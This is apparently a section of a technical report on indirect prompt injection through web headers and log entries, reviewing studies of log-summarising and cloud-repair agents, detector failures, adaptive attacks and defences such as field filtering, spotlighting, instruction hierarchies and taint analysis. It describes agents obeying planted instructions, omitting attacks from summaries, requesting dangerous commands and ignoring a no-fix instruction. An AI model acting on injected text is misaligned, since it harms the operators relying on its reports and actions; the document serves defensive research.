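The trials give little information about metadata, because only the raw responses included headers and the researchers did not report results by where each instruction originally appeared. The only task was summarising web pages, so the rates may differ for other tasks, such as reading logs.

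Some models noticed an instruction without obeying it. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed one out in 25 percent of trials, and the small models in 5 percent. In six trials, however, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

Andrews tested headers directly, on a much smaller scale. She ran Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in Claude Code, where they saw her test headers while doing everyday jobs such as checking whether a site was online. By default, none of the models acted on the instructions. When the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, they followed the instructions in the headers in seven of nine runs. A user might naturally ask for this when, for example, an agent has to install a product from its maker's website. The user probably means the directions on the page, but the agent has little reason to treat a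 header from the same server differently.

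## How often do models obey instructions found in logs?

How often models obey instructions in logs depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. In two controlled studies from spring 2026, the rate ranged from zero to 96 percent. One study tested whether instructions in security logs could make a model misreport an attack, and the other whether agents that repair cloud systems would run commands planted in logs. The leading models of late 2026 resist known attacks much better, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not report separate results for logs.

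### One small model reading security logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on security log entries that a program generated in the format of two public datasets. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. In each test, 120 of the 200 entries recorded an attack, such as an attempt to break into a database or guess passwords, and the other 80 recorded ordinary traffic.

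The researchers added an instruction to each malicious entry, in a randomly chosen field that an outsider could write to, such as the browser name or the attempted user name. They compared four kinds of instruction: plain commands to disregard the model's task, instructions attributed to a person with authority, instructions that imitated the structure of the log or of a finished analysis, and instructions that resembled encoded text.

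An attack succeeded if the model classified a malicious entry as benign or recommended doing nothing about it. A summary failed if it left out the attack, accepted the planted instruction, or gave a verdict of "harmless" that the entry contradicted. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with no defence and with three simple defences, averaged over the four kinds of instruction.

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommendation | All tasks |
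|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Tags around each field and a warning | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Tags, warning and a filter for suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Tags, warning and restricted answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

These averages understate what a competent attacker could achieve, because they include instructions that hardly ever worked. The encoded-looking text never succeeded, and the plain orders never changed a classification. An attacker would presumably choose instructions that claim authority or imitate structure, for which the average was about 51 percent without a defence and 24 percent with restricted answers.

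gpt-4o-mini made no errors on the malicious entries with encoded-looking text, so it could recognise the attacks when the added text had no effect on it. This helps to rule out poor attack recognition as the reason for a high failure rate. The study has no results for malicious entries without an added instruction, which would have tested this directly.

### How an accurate summary can fail

Without a defence, instructions that imitated the log's structure succeeded in 17 percent of classifications but 96 percent of summaries. They still succeeded in 75 percent of summaries with tags and a warning in place.

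A classifier has to output a label, and "benign" is plainly wrong for an obvious break-in. Writing a summary also involves deciding what to mention, what to omit and how serious to make the event sound. Suppose a visitor to the small railway's website sends a request designed to copy its customer database, and the assistant reports only that an outside visitor requested the timetable at 09:14 and received an error. That report could be true, but the engineer wouldn't learn about the attempted theft, the only important thing in the entry.

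Pandey and Bhujang report that the instructions imitating structure almost never produced an explicit "benign" label in a summary. They conclude that a monitor searching only for such labels would miss nearly all the failures. However, it is unclear how many summaries failed purely by omission, without making a false statement. They don't give a number, and the one failed summary they print calls the traffic benign, which is hard to reconcile with the rate of zero in their results.

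An analyst can catch an omission only by comparing the summary with the original entries, which the summary was meant to save them from reading.

### Why restricted answers did not always help

Restricting a model's answers prevents it from repeating whatever text an attacker wants. In this study, software limited the model's classification to "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", and its recommendation to one of three prepared sentences. Attacks succeeded least often, on average, against this defence, but a simpler defence worked better against false claims of authority.

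Without a defence, those claims led the model to classify 68 percent of malicious entries as benign. Tags and a warning reduced this to 15 percent, but the rate rose to 33 percent when the researchers also restricted the model's answers. Each figure is uncertain by roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

The restriction takes effect only after the model has read the entry, when the false claim may already have changed how it weighs the evidence. The software can ensure that the answer is permitted, but not that it is correct. This explains why the restriction might not help, but not why it would make the results worse. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having to choose between two answers makes an uncertain model more likely to answer "benign". But they describe three permitted labels, including "suspicious", so this explanation seems incomplete.

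Limiting a model to a set of permitted answers works better for Datadog's issue-sorting agent than for a security assistant. A wrong label does little harm when sorting issues, but a security assistant's permitted answers include the one the attacker wants.

### Eight models that could request commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. The models could read logs and error reports in real Amazon cloud services and request commands, which the test software recorded but did not run.

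Shah wrote 42 texts for the agents to read. Ten were harmless, and 32 contained a planted command, such as one to give somebody extra permissions, send out data or run an outsider's program. Some of the attack texts were blatant, and others looked like ordinary repair advice. Each model read each text five times under each of three system prompts, giving 160 attack trials and 50 harmless trials per model and prompt.

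The main prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. Shah counted a verbatim execution when the first dangerous command an agent requested was exactly the planted one. The wider measure, influence, included any dangerous command, even one the agent composed itself.

| Model | Planted command, verbatim | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command after a harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
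| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Verbatim execution is clearer evidence of obedience, but it misses cases in which an agent edits the planted command before using it. In one trial, Gemini removed a web address it had identified as suspicious from a command and requested the rest. That would have changed a setting in a live system, giving the attacker part of what they wanted.

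The influence rate includes such cases, but also commands that the attacker never asked for. Shah identified dangerous commands by searching for text patterns and did not check their accuracy, so a few of the commands counted may have been sensible repairs. Each trial ended at the first dangerous command. An agent that started with a command of its own might have run the planted one later, so the true rates for planted commands could be higher.

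Most of these rates are well above the 8 percent maximum that Khodayari and colleagues found for small models summarising web pages. A debugging agent is looking for a fix, and the planted text contains one. Devstral's justification for one planted command was "The resolution is documented in the logs".

Shah also argues that models can recognise an attack without resisting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out an injection in 115 of its 160 trials and requested a dangerous command in 31. These counts add up to fewer than 160, so the two may never have happened in the same trial. The same is true of Opus, which pointed out an injection in 128 trials and requested a dangerous command in 25. Gemini's edited command is better evidence for Shah's argument.

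### Obedience or habit?

Some of the harmless texts were reports of faults that engineers had already repaired, with the commands they had used. Llama requested a dangerous command in 22 of its 50 harmless trials, so part of its high influence rate probably comes from a tendency to run any command it reads. Even a perfect detector of malicious text would not prevent this, because the agent could still repeat an old repair on a system that now works.

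Claude Opus requested dangerous commands about as often after harmless texts as after attacks, so its influence rate is not evidence that attackers made it more dangerous overall, although it did sometimes run their exact commands. Claude Sonnet requested dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of attack trials and in none of the harmless trials, but it never ran a planted command. The planted texts therefore seem to have affected Sonnet indirectly. These comparisons are rough because the harmless texts were not copies of the attack texts with the commands removed.

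Another prompt told the agents to investigate and report without carrying out any fixes. With this prompt, no model requested a dangerous command after a harmless text, and seven of the eight models ran planted commands in less than 2 percent of attack trials. Llama still ran them in 30 percent, against its instructions. A habit of requesting dangerous commands cannot explain this, because Llama requested none after harmless texts.

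This prompt worked much better on most models than the warnings in Tenet's Agentjacking tests, which told coding agents to ignore untrusted data. The agents and attacks were different, and an order to run nothing is also easier to follow because the model doesn't have to work out who wrote each piece of text. Shah also recommends removing tools an agent doesn't need and requiring a person's approval for any change.

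The remaining prompt told agents to carry out fixes directly. On the six texts designed to make an agent run an outsider's program, GPT-4o requested the planted commands in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 under the main prompt, while Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model requested them in any trial.

### Why detectors missed the planted text

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell services that scan text for prompt injection. Shah ran these and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI alongside the agents, without letting the scanners block anything. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack texts, a blatant one, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's Bedrock service did not inspect tool results, so it could not have caught the attacks. ProtectAI's classifier also flagged one attack, along with one harmless text.

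According to Shah, the detectors recognised the same planted text without the surrounding log, though *LogJack* gives no counts for this comparison. Shah thinks the detectors had learned to look for direct orders to a model, and that time stamps, service names and error codes made the planted text look like routine operational data.

Real incident reports often contain commands, so a stricter detector might flag many legitimate reports. The engineers would then have to read the flagged reports themselves or turn the detector off.

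One person wrote all 32 attack texts. A detector that misses all of them could still catch about a tenth of similar attacks, though that would be poor protection. The vendors may have improved their products since April 2026. Google told Shah that bypasses of its AI guardrails were outside its reward programme "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is", but this doesn't show whether it planned to fix the problem.

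Shah reports that checking the commands an agent requested worked somewhat better than checking the text it read, because dangerous commands have recognisable patterns. An approval rule can also block a dangerous command without determining whether it came from an attacker or the model.

### Newer models

Several of the models in these studies were already old in spring 2026. GPT-4o, gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. Even Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest verbatim rate in LogJack, has a successor that Anthropic describes as more resistant to prompt injection.

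The companies' own safety reports suggest that resistance to known attacks has improved considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,804 attacks devised in public competitions. The attacks covered coding, tool use, and controlling a computer through its screen. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble an agent reading logs, the figure was 0.0 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest competitor, was at 9.2 percent, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent.

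OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from a very similar Gray Swan test. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 8.5 percent against Astra and 27.0 percent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own automated attacker succeeded in 0.21 percent of attempts against Astra, down from 3.77 percent. OpenAI had trained Astra against this kind of attacker, so the Gray Swan result is better evidence of a general improvement.

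A model that resists attacks from a hostile user may not resist attacks in data equally well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, roughly one seventy-fifth of its rate for indirect ones. Cheaper models may also be weaker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol fails more than ten times as often as Astra. Cross is a secondary source, and the comparison holds only if both figures come from the same test.

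The exact rates in the two log studies are therefore probably out of date, at least for companies that use the leading models. Similarly, a simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from older findings predicted that plain orders would change 92 percent of undefended classifications, but the real figure for gpt-4o-mini was zero.

Their result for summaries is harder to update. Gray Swan's scenarios involve serious actions, such as stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. A summary that leaves out a break-in would not count as a successful attack, so a model with a low score may still write unreliable summaries of hostile logs.

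The problem persists in newer models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks during long office tasks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 too, as it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Attackers who adapt

Fable 5.1 did much worse in tests where attackers could learn from failed attempts, which neither log study allowed. In these tests, reported by Anthropic, Gray Swan trained automated attackers on 40 coding scenarios and gave them 200 attempts at each. One attacker succeeded in 9 percent of attempts. A stronger version succeeded in 57 percent, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added a scanner that checks tool results before the model acts on them, the stronger attacker succeeded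 in 13 percent of attempts, but still at least once in 36 scenarios.

Anthropic considers this a very permissive test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts may attract attention. This objection applies only partly to logs. An outsider can send a website thousands of requests for almost nothing, and automated probing is so common that the extra requests may go unnoticed. But the outsider normally can't see the assistant's answer, which makes it hard to learn from failures.

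The successful attacks by the stronger version all affected an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 when a classifier decides that the request involves risky cybersecurity work, and it did so for about 64 percent of requests in this test. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The same switch could plausibly happen with security logs, because an assistant investigating a break-in handles a lot of text about attacks. A company that pays for the newest model might then have an older one reading the entries that an attacker wrote. In Gray Swan's test with fixed attacks, however, the switch did not make successful attacks more common.

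### Real logs and real readers

Both log studies used artificial text. Real logging software truncates long values, converts characters and adds fields. Pandey and Bhujang note that these changes could make attacks easier or harder. Their model also read one entry at a time, whereas a deployed assistant may receive hundreds together.

Shah put the texts directly into cloud storage. A customer who causes an error can often get some of their input into the error message, but could not normally write a whole incident report in a company's private settings store. The results for incident reports therefore show how an agent would respond to the text, but not whether a stranger could put it there.

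The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another study, which did include getting text into the records. The experimenters sent requests that left misleading telemetry, meaning the logs, alerts and measurements that a running system produces about itself. Agents managing the system read this telemetry and compromised their own server clusters. The survey gives no success rate.

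Neither log study tested a commercial assistant or the people who use one. A misleading summary does harm only if somebody relies on it. An analyst with other alarms about the same visitor might ignore the summary, but one who has read months of accurate summaries might be less careful.

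## Can fields be cleaned or marked before the model reads them?

A developer can keep an outsider's text away from the model by dropping the field, replacing it with a value from a fixed list, or having ordinary code read it instead. These measures reduce the effect of the attacker's wording, but each can also hide something an analyst needs. Alternatively, the developer can give the model the full text and mark it as data. This preserves the information, but attackers who adapt to the marks still succeed nearly always against simple ones and about a tenth of the time against some of the best.

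Suppose that the small railway's timetable page starts to fail one night, and the log fills with lines like this:

```
198.51.100.23 - - [04/Dec/2026:02:41:07 +0000] "GET /timetable HTTP/1.1" 500 312 "-" "PondSkater/2.2 (please mind the gap)"
```

Status 500 means something went wrong on the server. Nobody knows the cause yet, which is that PondSkater 2.2, a browser released that evening, requests the page in a way the server can't handle. Other browsers work. The browser's maker has again added a comment, which is harmless but happens to be phrased as a request. In the morning an engineer asks the company's AI assistant why the page is failing.

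### Leaving the field out

The application that builds the prompt can select only some of the columns:

```
time=02:41:07 path=/timetable status=500
```

An instruction in the browser name can't affect the model now, because the model never receives it. The visitor also supplies the path, so the application should include the path only if it matches a real page on the site.

The assistant can now report when the failures began and that they affect the timetable. It can't detect that all the failed requests came from one version of one browser, so the engineer will probably waste time looking for a recent change to the server. If the engineer had only asked how many requests failed overnight, leaving out the browser name would not have affected the answer.

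Dropping fields works well for routine jobs, such as a daily count of errors, because the developer knows in advance which fields the job needs. In an investigation, nobody knows at the start which field contains the relevant information, so dropping fields works badly.

### Replacing text with a typed value

A program can instead convert the browser name to one of a few permitted values, such as Chrome, Firefox, Safari or Other, and pass on the version as a number:

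```
time=02:41:07 path=/timetable status=500 browser=other version=2.2
```

This gives the assistant most of the answer, which is that the failures all involve version 2.2 of some unusual software. The engineer still has to open the log to find the name. A fixed list gives the least information about new or unusual software, which is often what an investigator is looking for.

A simple program can sort browser names, but it can't pick out the important facts in a bug report. For text like that, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, use two models. A "quarantined" model reads the outsider's text and passes its findings to a "privileged" model, which chooses the actions. The findings can contain only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold an attacker's sentence.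 (A long list of numbers could encode one, so they also limit the length of lists.)

They built a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent this way, and none of the instructions they injected succeeded. The privileged model in the bug-fixing agent never reads the bug report. It receives the type of bug, some line numbers, and the position of each suspect file in a list of the project's files. Software then converts that position back into the file's path, which is safe only if no attacker named the file, because a file name can itself carry instructions, as it did in Tenable's tests on code editors.

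Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that only give a model false information. A dishonest review could still lead the quarantined model to rate a bad product 10 out of 10. Their shopping agent uses the median rating, so one review makes little difference, but a security assistant judging a single log entry has no such protection. An ordinary program that converts browser names won't follow instructions hidden in its input, although a visitor can still pretend to be using Firefox.

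### Letting ordinary code read the log

An assistant can answer many questions about a log without reading most of it. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes Sieve, a system in which a model writes a short program to search the log. The model receives the analyst's question and some sample lines that show the log's layout. Its program then runs over the whole log in a sandbox that blocks network access and changes to files. If the program crashes or its output has the wrong form, the model can try again up to four times.

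For the railway, the program might count failures by browser and print this:

```
failures   browser
41         PondSkater/2.2 (please mind the gap)
```

The engineer now has the name and version. The model hasn't read this table, and the application should not send it to the model for a summary, because that would put the visitor's text in the prompt. The drawback is that the engineer loses the chance to discover something the question didn't cover. If the question had been about failures per hour, the program would have printed a correct table that didn't mention browsers.

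Luo and colleagues tested Sieve with 133 questions about five kinds of log. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and wrong records, and Sieve averaged 0.94. On complicated questions, such as which users logged in from two addresses within a minute, it averaged about 0.90. Scripts that the researchers wrote to imitate a hurried analyst averaged 0.66.

The sample lines are the weak point because they come from the log and may contain an outsider's text. The prompt for one question about SSH included about 200 of them. Using fewer makes the programs less accurate. The average score was 0.76 with a single sample line and 0.88 with 100 random lines, and it reached 0.94 only when the prompt also included an example of every format in the log. A developer could keep the format and remove the outsider's words by blanking out the parts of each example that vary, but none of the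 set-ups in the study did this.

Luo and colleagues concede that a planted line among the samples could lead the model to write a plausible program that returns wrong results. They instruct the model to treat the lines only as examples, and the sandbox limits the damage, but they describe these protections as "not guarantees". They also argue that an analyst would have to deal with such a line anyway. That is true, but the analyst is better off seeing the strange line than having a program silently skip it.

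Sieve still has an advantage over a model that summarises the log directly, because an engineer can inspect the program and see, for example, that it excludes a particular address. A reader can't tell from a summary alone that it leaves out a break-in. For partly untrusted logs, Luo and colleagues suggest having a person review each program before it runs, or generating several programs and comparing their results.

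### Why escaping works for SQL

To give the model the whole entry, an application can put marks around the visitor's text:

```
<visitor_text>PondSkater/2.2 (please mind the gap)</visitor_text>
```

The engineer loses nothing, because the assistant can still read the name, the version and the comment. But the protection depends entirely on the model treating the marked words as information and not as a request.

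Databases have a reliable way to do this. SQL, the language of most database queries, puts text values between single quotation marks, so a surname with an apostrophe causes trouble:

```
surname = 'O'Brien'
surname = 'O''Brien'
```

In the first line, the value ends after the O, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The second line is correct because it uses escaping, in which two quotation marks in a row stand for an apostrophe. SQL's grammar is fixed, and in its standard form only a single quotation mark can end such a value, so a program that doubles every quotation mark can handle every possible surname.

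Nobody knows an equivalent rule for English. No particular character or word begins an instruction, so a program has nothing to double or remove. "Please mind the gap" is an instruction on a station platform and a joke in a browser's name, and only the context shows which it is. Putting the phrase in quotation marks wouldn't change this. A filter could remove phrases known from past attacks, but David C warns against relying on such a filter because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

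Software can at least stop an outsider from forging the marks. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, points out that special tokens separate the roles in a prompt, and that the software that converts text to tokens never produces them from the contents of a message. This is similar to escaping a quotation mark, but a model has only learned from training not to follow text in certain places, and nothing guarantees that it will apply what it learned.

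David C calls the comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection dangerous because it suggests a complete fix is available. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and is now rare on websites because years of breaches led to safer defaults. A developer who expects the same with prompt injection may trust a product that claims to stop it. David C recommends marking data, but only as a way to make attacks harder, and says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

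### Spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to mark data in the text itself. The simplest, delimiting, puts symbols before and after the data and tells the model to obey nothing between them. Another, datamarking, repeats a symbol throughout the data, so that no part of it looks like ordinary text:

```
PondSkater/2.2^(please^mind^the^gap)
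```

The system prompt explains the change, and the model can still read the words.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's test of marking emails for its Gemini models. Google inserted a marker every eight characters in the body and in two metadata fields, the sender and the subject. Its experiments suggested that the markers had little effect on the quality of summaries and worked mainly by breaking up words that would otherwise trigger the model. If so, the model hadn't really learned to check who wrote the text, which is why Google expected the defence to miss some attacks.

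Spotlighting works much less well against attackers who know about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. On a benchmark of agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1 percent of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The same happened with "sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the data. In a public competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

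Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Someone who plants text in a log and never sees the assistant's answer would do worse than these attackers. Even so, the 1 percent figure is mostly due to the age of the attacks.

The weakness of marks is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style counts for more inside a model than its role tags. They also examined 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data and measured how strongly the model internally represented each planted text as coming from a more trusted role. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent of the time where it was highest.

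### Ranking instructions by source

Model developers can also train models to respect marks. OpenAI trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, then anything in tool output. This is hard for models to learn. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

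*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the hierarchy as a procedure that starts with every possible response and goes through the roles in order of priority, keeping only the responses that each role's instructions allow. If a role's instructions would leave no response, the model ignores them.

Under this definition, the hierarchy applies only when instructions conflict. The engineer asked why the timetable was failing, and adding a reminder to mind the gap would not violate that request. Similarly, a planted instruction to leave one event out of a summary might not conflict with anything the user said. OpenAI's published rules for its models are stricter than the procedure because they give tool messages "no authority".

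Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as answering in a particular format or keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote a conflicting message from a lower-priority role, tried it on GPT-5-Mini, and revised it using the results. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward for following the higher-priority instruction. Some tasks also penalised needless refusals, since a model can score well on security by refusing everything.

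Training raised the model's average score on 16 tests from 84 to 94 percent. On OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks through tool output, the trained model resisted 100 percent, up from 44 percent before training. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for each success, and let them refine their attempts. They defeated the original model on 36.2 percent of tasks and the trained one on 11.7 percent, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one. When the researchers added a monitor that checked the model's answers, the figure fell to 7.1 percent.

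These are substantial gains, but the perfect score on fixed attacks again overstated the protection. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the defended model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily. The defensive training also made the model's ordinary answers slightly less popular. Adding measures such as sandwiching helped the original model, but did little for the trained one and sometimes made it less secure, so a developer can't assume that adding another defence will improve security.

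Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested whether untrusted text is safer in tool output, which is supposed to have the least authority. They used seven models that graded other models' answers, and presented the untrusted answer either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. They then searched automatically for attacks on each layout. The models were easier to manipulate with the tool call in 29 of 60 comparisons, harder to manipulate in one, and showed no clear difference in the other 30.

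The effect was strongest when the models marked a mathematics answer as correct or incorrect. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2 percent of the time with a warning in the system prompt and the answer in the user's message. They succeeded 63 percent of the time with the answer in a tool result and warnings in both places. Gros and Gleave suspect that training teaches models to treat tools as a source of facts, so a false claim that something has already passed a check is more convincing when it comes from a tool.

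This is a problem for assistants that read logs, because log entries normally arrive as tool output and the assistant is supposed to believe most of what they contain. A model could follow a rule against obeying tool output perfectly and still accept a visitor's false claim that a request was part of an approved test. The claim is a statement rather than an instruction, and the hierarchy has no rule about which statements to believe.

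### Marks inside the model

The most recent approaches mark the model's internal numbers instead of the text. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally, the word "mind" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's browser, so the model has to infer which source it came from using the surrounding text.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second list of numbers to each token's embedding to mark the token's level in the instruction hierarchy. The model learns one list for each level during training. The application that builds the prompt specifies the level, so outsiders can't change it through the text they write.

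*ASIDE* instead rotates the embeddings of data. It splits the numbers in each embedding into pairs and gives each pair a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). If part of the embedding for "mind" is (0.3, 0.8) in an instruction, it is (−0.8, 0.3) in data. The rotation is fixed and keeps all the information about the word. The model learns to use the difference through ordinary training alone, with no examples of attacks.

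Averaged over six models, ASIDE reduced the success of one set of planted instructions from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, and of another from 45.6 to 28.1 percent. Adding a learned list of numbers barely improved on an ordinary model with special tokens around the data. Both methods made data and instructions perfectly distinguishable at the start of processing, but the difference faded in later layers with the added list, while ASIDE's rotation preserved more of it. These experiments used fixed attacks, single exchanges and models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

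Penman's overlays are small trained components that renew the mark as the text passes through the model, adjusting the model's internal numbers at the marked words in every layer except the first. The original model stays unchanged and behaves exactly as before when nothing is marked. On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the overlays reduced the success rate of one set of fixed attacks from 99 percent to 0.5 percent, while spotlighting reduced it only to 84 percent. Simpler adjustments at the same words worked almost as well, so the location of the mark seems to matter more than its exact form.

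The model could also still read the marked text. In a test with 500 marked passages, it quoted every one exactly, so the railway's engineer would still learn the browser's full name.

Adaptive attacks were more successful here too. When an attacking model rewrote its instructions to get around the overlay, it succeeded on 10.8 percent of items, compared with 97 percent without an overlay. An attacker with full access to the model's internal numbers succeeded on 72 percent of 50 items, or 14 percent after Penman trained the overlay against such attacks. An outsider who plants text in a log is unlikely to have that access, so 10.8 percent is probably the more relevant figure. That is a good result for a model of this size, but the overlay would not stop a persistent attacker.

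Most companies can't add these marks because they use a model through its provider's service and have no access to its internals. Gros and Gleave suggest that providers offer a dedicated way to submit untrusted text, which could make such marks available to everyone. The application would still have to know which words to mark. It could easily mark the whole log entry, but that would treat the server's own status code as untrusted. To mark only the browser name, the application needs a record of which part the visitor wrote, which a flattened log line may lack.

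## Can taint analysis find the paths from a field to a prompt?

Taint analysis can find many of these paths when the whole path lies in one program's code, but metadata seldom stays within one program. A browser name usually passes through a log file or database and several separate programs before it reaches a prompt, and GitHub's widely used scanner, CodeQL, treats stored data as safe by default. Researchers' tools for language model applications mostly examine the code that handles the model's output, which may end up in a command or a database query. GitHub began adding checks for prompts to CodeQL in 2026. In one trial, nearly every path these checks reported was real, but more than half started in text boxes meant for user input.

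### Sources, sinks and sanitisers

Taint analysis marks untrusted data where it enters a program (the source), follows it from variable to variable, and raises an alert if it reaches a sensitive operation (the sink) still marked. In the classic case, the source is a web form and the sink is a database command. For the small railway's assistant, the source is the line of code that reads the User-Agent header, and the sink is the line that sends a prompt to the model.

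Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do, count Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) among the foundations of their subject. Denning gave every piece of data a security class and put the classes in order, so that data may move from class A to class B only if A ≤ B. When a program combines two values, the result takes the lowest class that is at least as high as both, written A ⊔ B. With only two classes, and trusted ≤ untrusted, the rule gives:

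```
trusted   ⊔ trusted   = trusted
trusted   ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
untrusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
```

A prompt that joins a developer's instructions to a visitor's browser name is therefore untrusted. Denning mainly wanted to prevent secrets from leaking, but the same rules for combining labels also work for keeping an outsider's data away from places where it could do harm.

An analysis also needs propagation rules, which specify the operations that pass the mark on. Copying a tainted value taints the copy, and joining it to other text taints the whole. Library functions are harder because the analysis often can't read their code, so somebody has to write a summary of what they do. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL describes one kind of summary for functions that preserve a value and another for functions that change it but still leave an attacker who controls the input with significant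 control over the output.

A sanitiser removes the mark only for particular sinks. Encoding a browser name makes it safe for a web page but not for a prompt, while checking it against a fixed list of permitted values makes it safe for both.

The Perl language brought this idea to ordinary programmers with its taint mode. Perl marks values that come from outside the program, including the contents of files, and stops the program before it uses such a value in a shell command or to change a file. To remove the mark, the programmer matches the value against a pattern and keeps the part that matched. Perl removes the mark even if the pattern accepts any text, so the protection depends on how carefully the programmer writes the pattern.

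### Watching a program run, or reading its code

Perl's taint mode is a dynamic analysis, meaning that it follows values while the program runs. TaintCheck, which James Newsome and Dawn Song described in 2005, did the same for compiled programs without needing their source code. It marked data from the network and raised an alert when that data was about to determine, for instance, which instruction ran next. A dynamic analysis works with real values, but it covers only the paths the program takes while being analyzed. TaintCheck also slowed some programs to a small fraction of their normal speed.

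Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover branches that haven't run in years. When the code doesn't determine which function a line will call, the analysis has to rely on an assumption, and it may report a path that can't occur or miss one that can.

Both kinds have trouble with what Denning called implicit flows. In an explicit flow, the program copies data from one place to another. In an implicit flow, the data only decides what the program does next:

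```
if page_exists(path):
    status = 200
else:
    status = 404
```

The visitor chose the path and so, in effect, chose the status, but the developer wrote both numbers and none of the visitor's text enters `status`. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis and Forward Symbolic Execution* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) points out that a purely dynamic analysis can't fully account for such flows, because it covers only the branch that ran. A static analysis can follow them, but then it taints almost everything, since nearly every value in a web server depends on the request somehow.

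Ignoring implicit flows is mostly harmless for prompt injection, because an attacker needs to get their own words into the prompt, and a value such as the number 404 can't contain them. One exception is code that decodes text with a lookup table. Each output character comes from the developer's table, and the visitor's text only determines which entry is used. An analysis that treats the table's contents as clean will lose the taint on an entire sentence.

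Schwartz and his co-authors use "undertainting" for missing marks, which cause the analysis to miss attacks, and "overtainting" for marks on data that an attacker can't affect. Overtainting produces false alarms, and engineers who get enough false alarms stop reading them.

### One header, line by line

Suppose that the railway has a single program that records visits and also answers questions about them. In simplified form, it might look like this:

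```
record_visit(request):
1   browser = request.header("User-Agent")
2   status  = send_page(request.path)
3   database.save(status, browser)

explain_failure():
4   row     = database.load_latest_failure()
5   prompt  = "Why did this request fail? "
              + row.status + " " + row.browser
6   answer  = model.ask(prompt)
```

The table shows the taint at each of these lines under two analyses. The first connects what the program saves to what it later loads, and the second treats data loaded from the database as untainted. Both ignore implicit flows.

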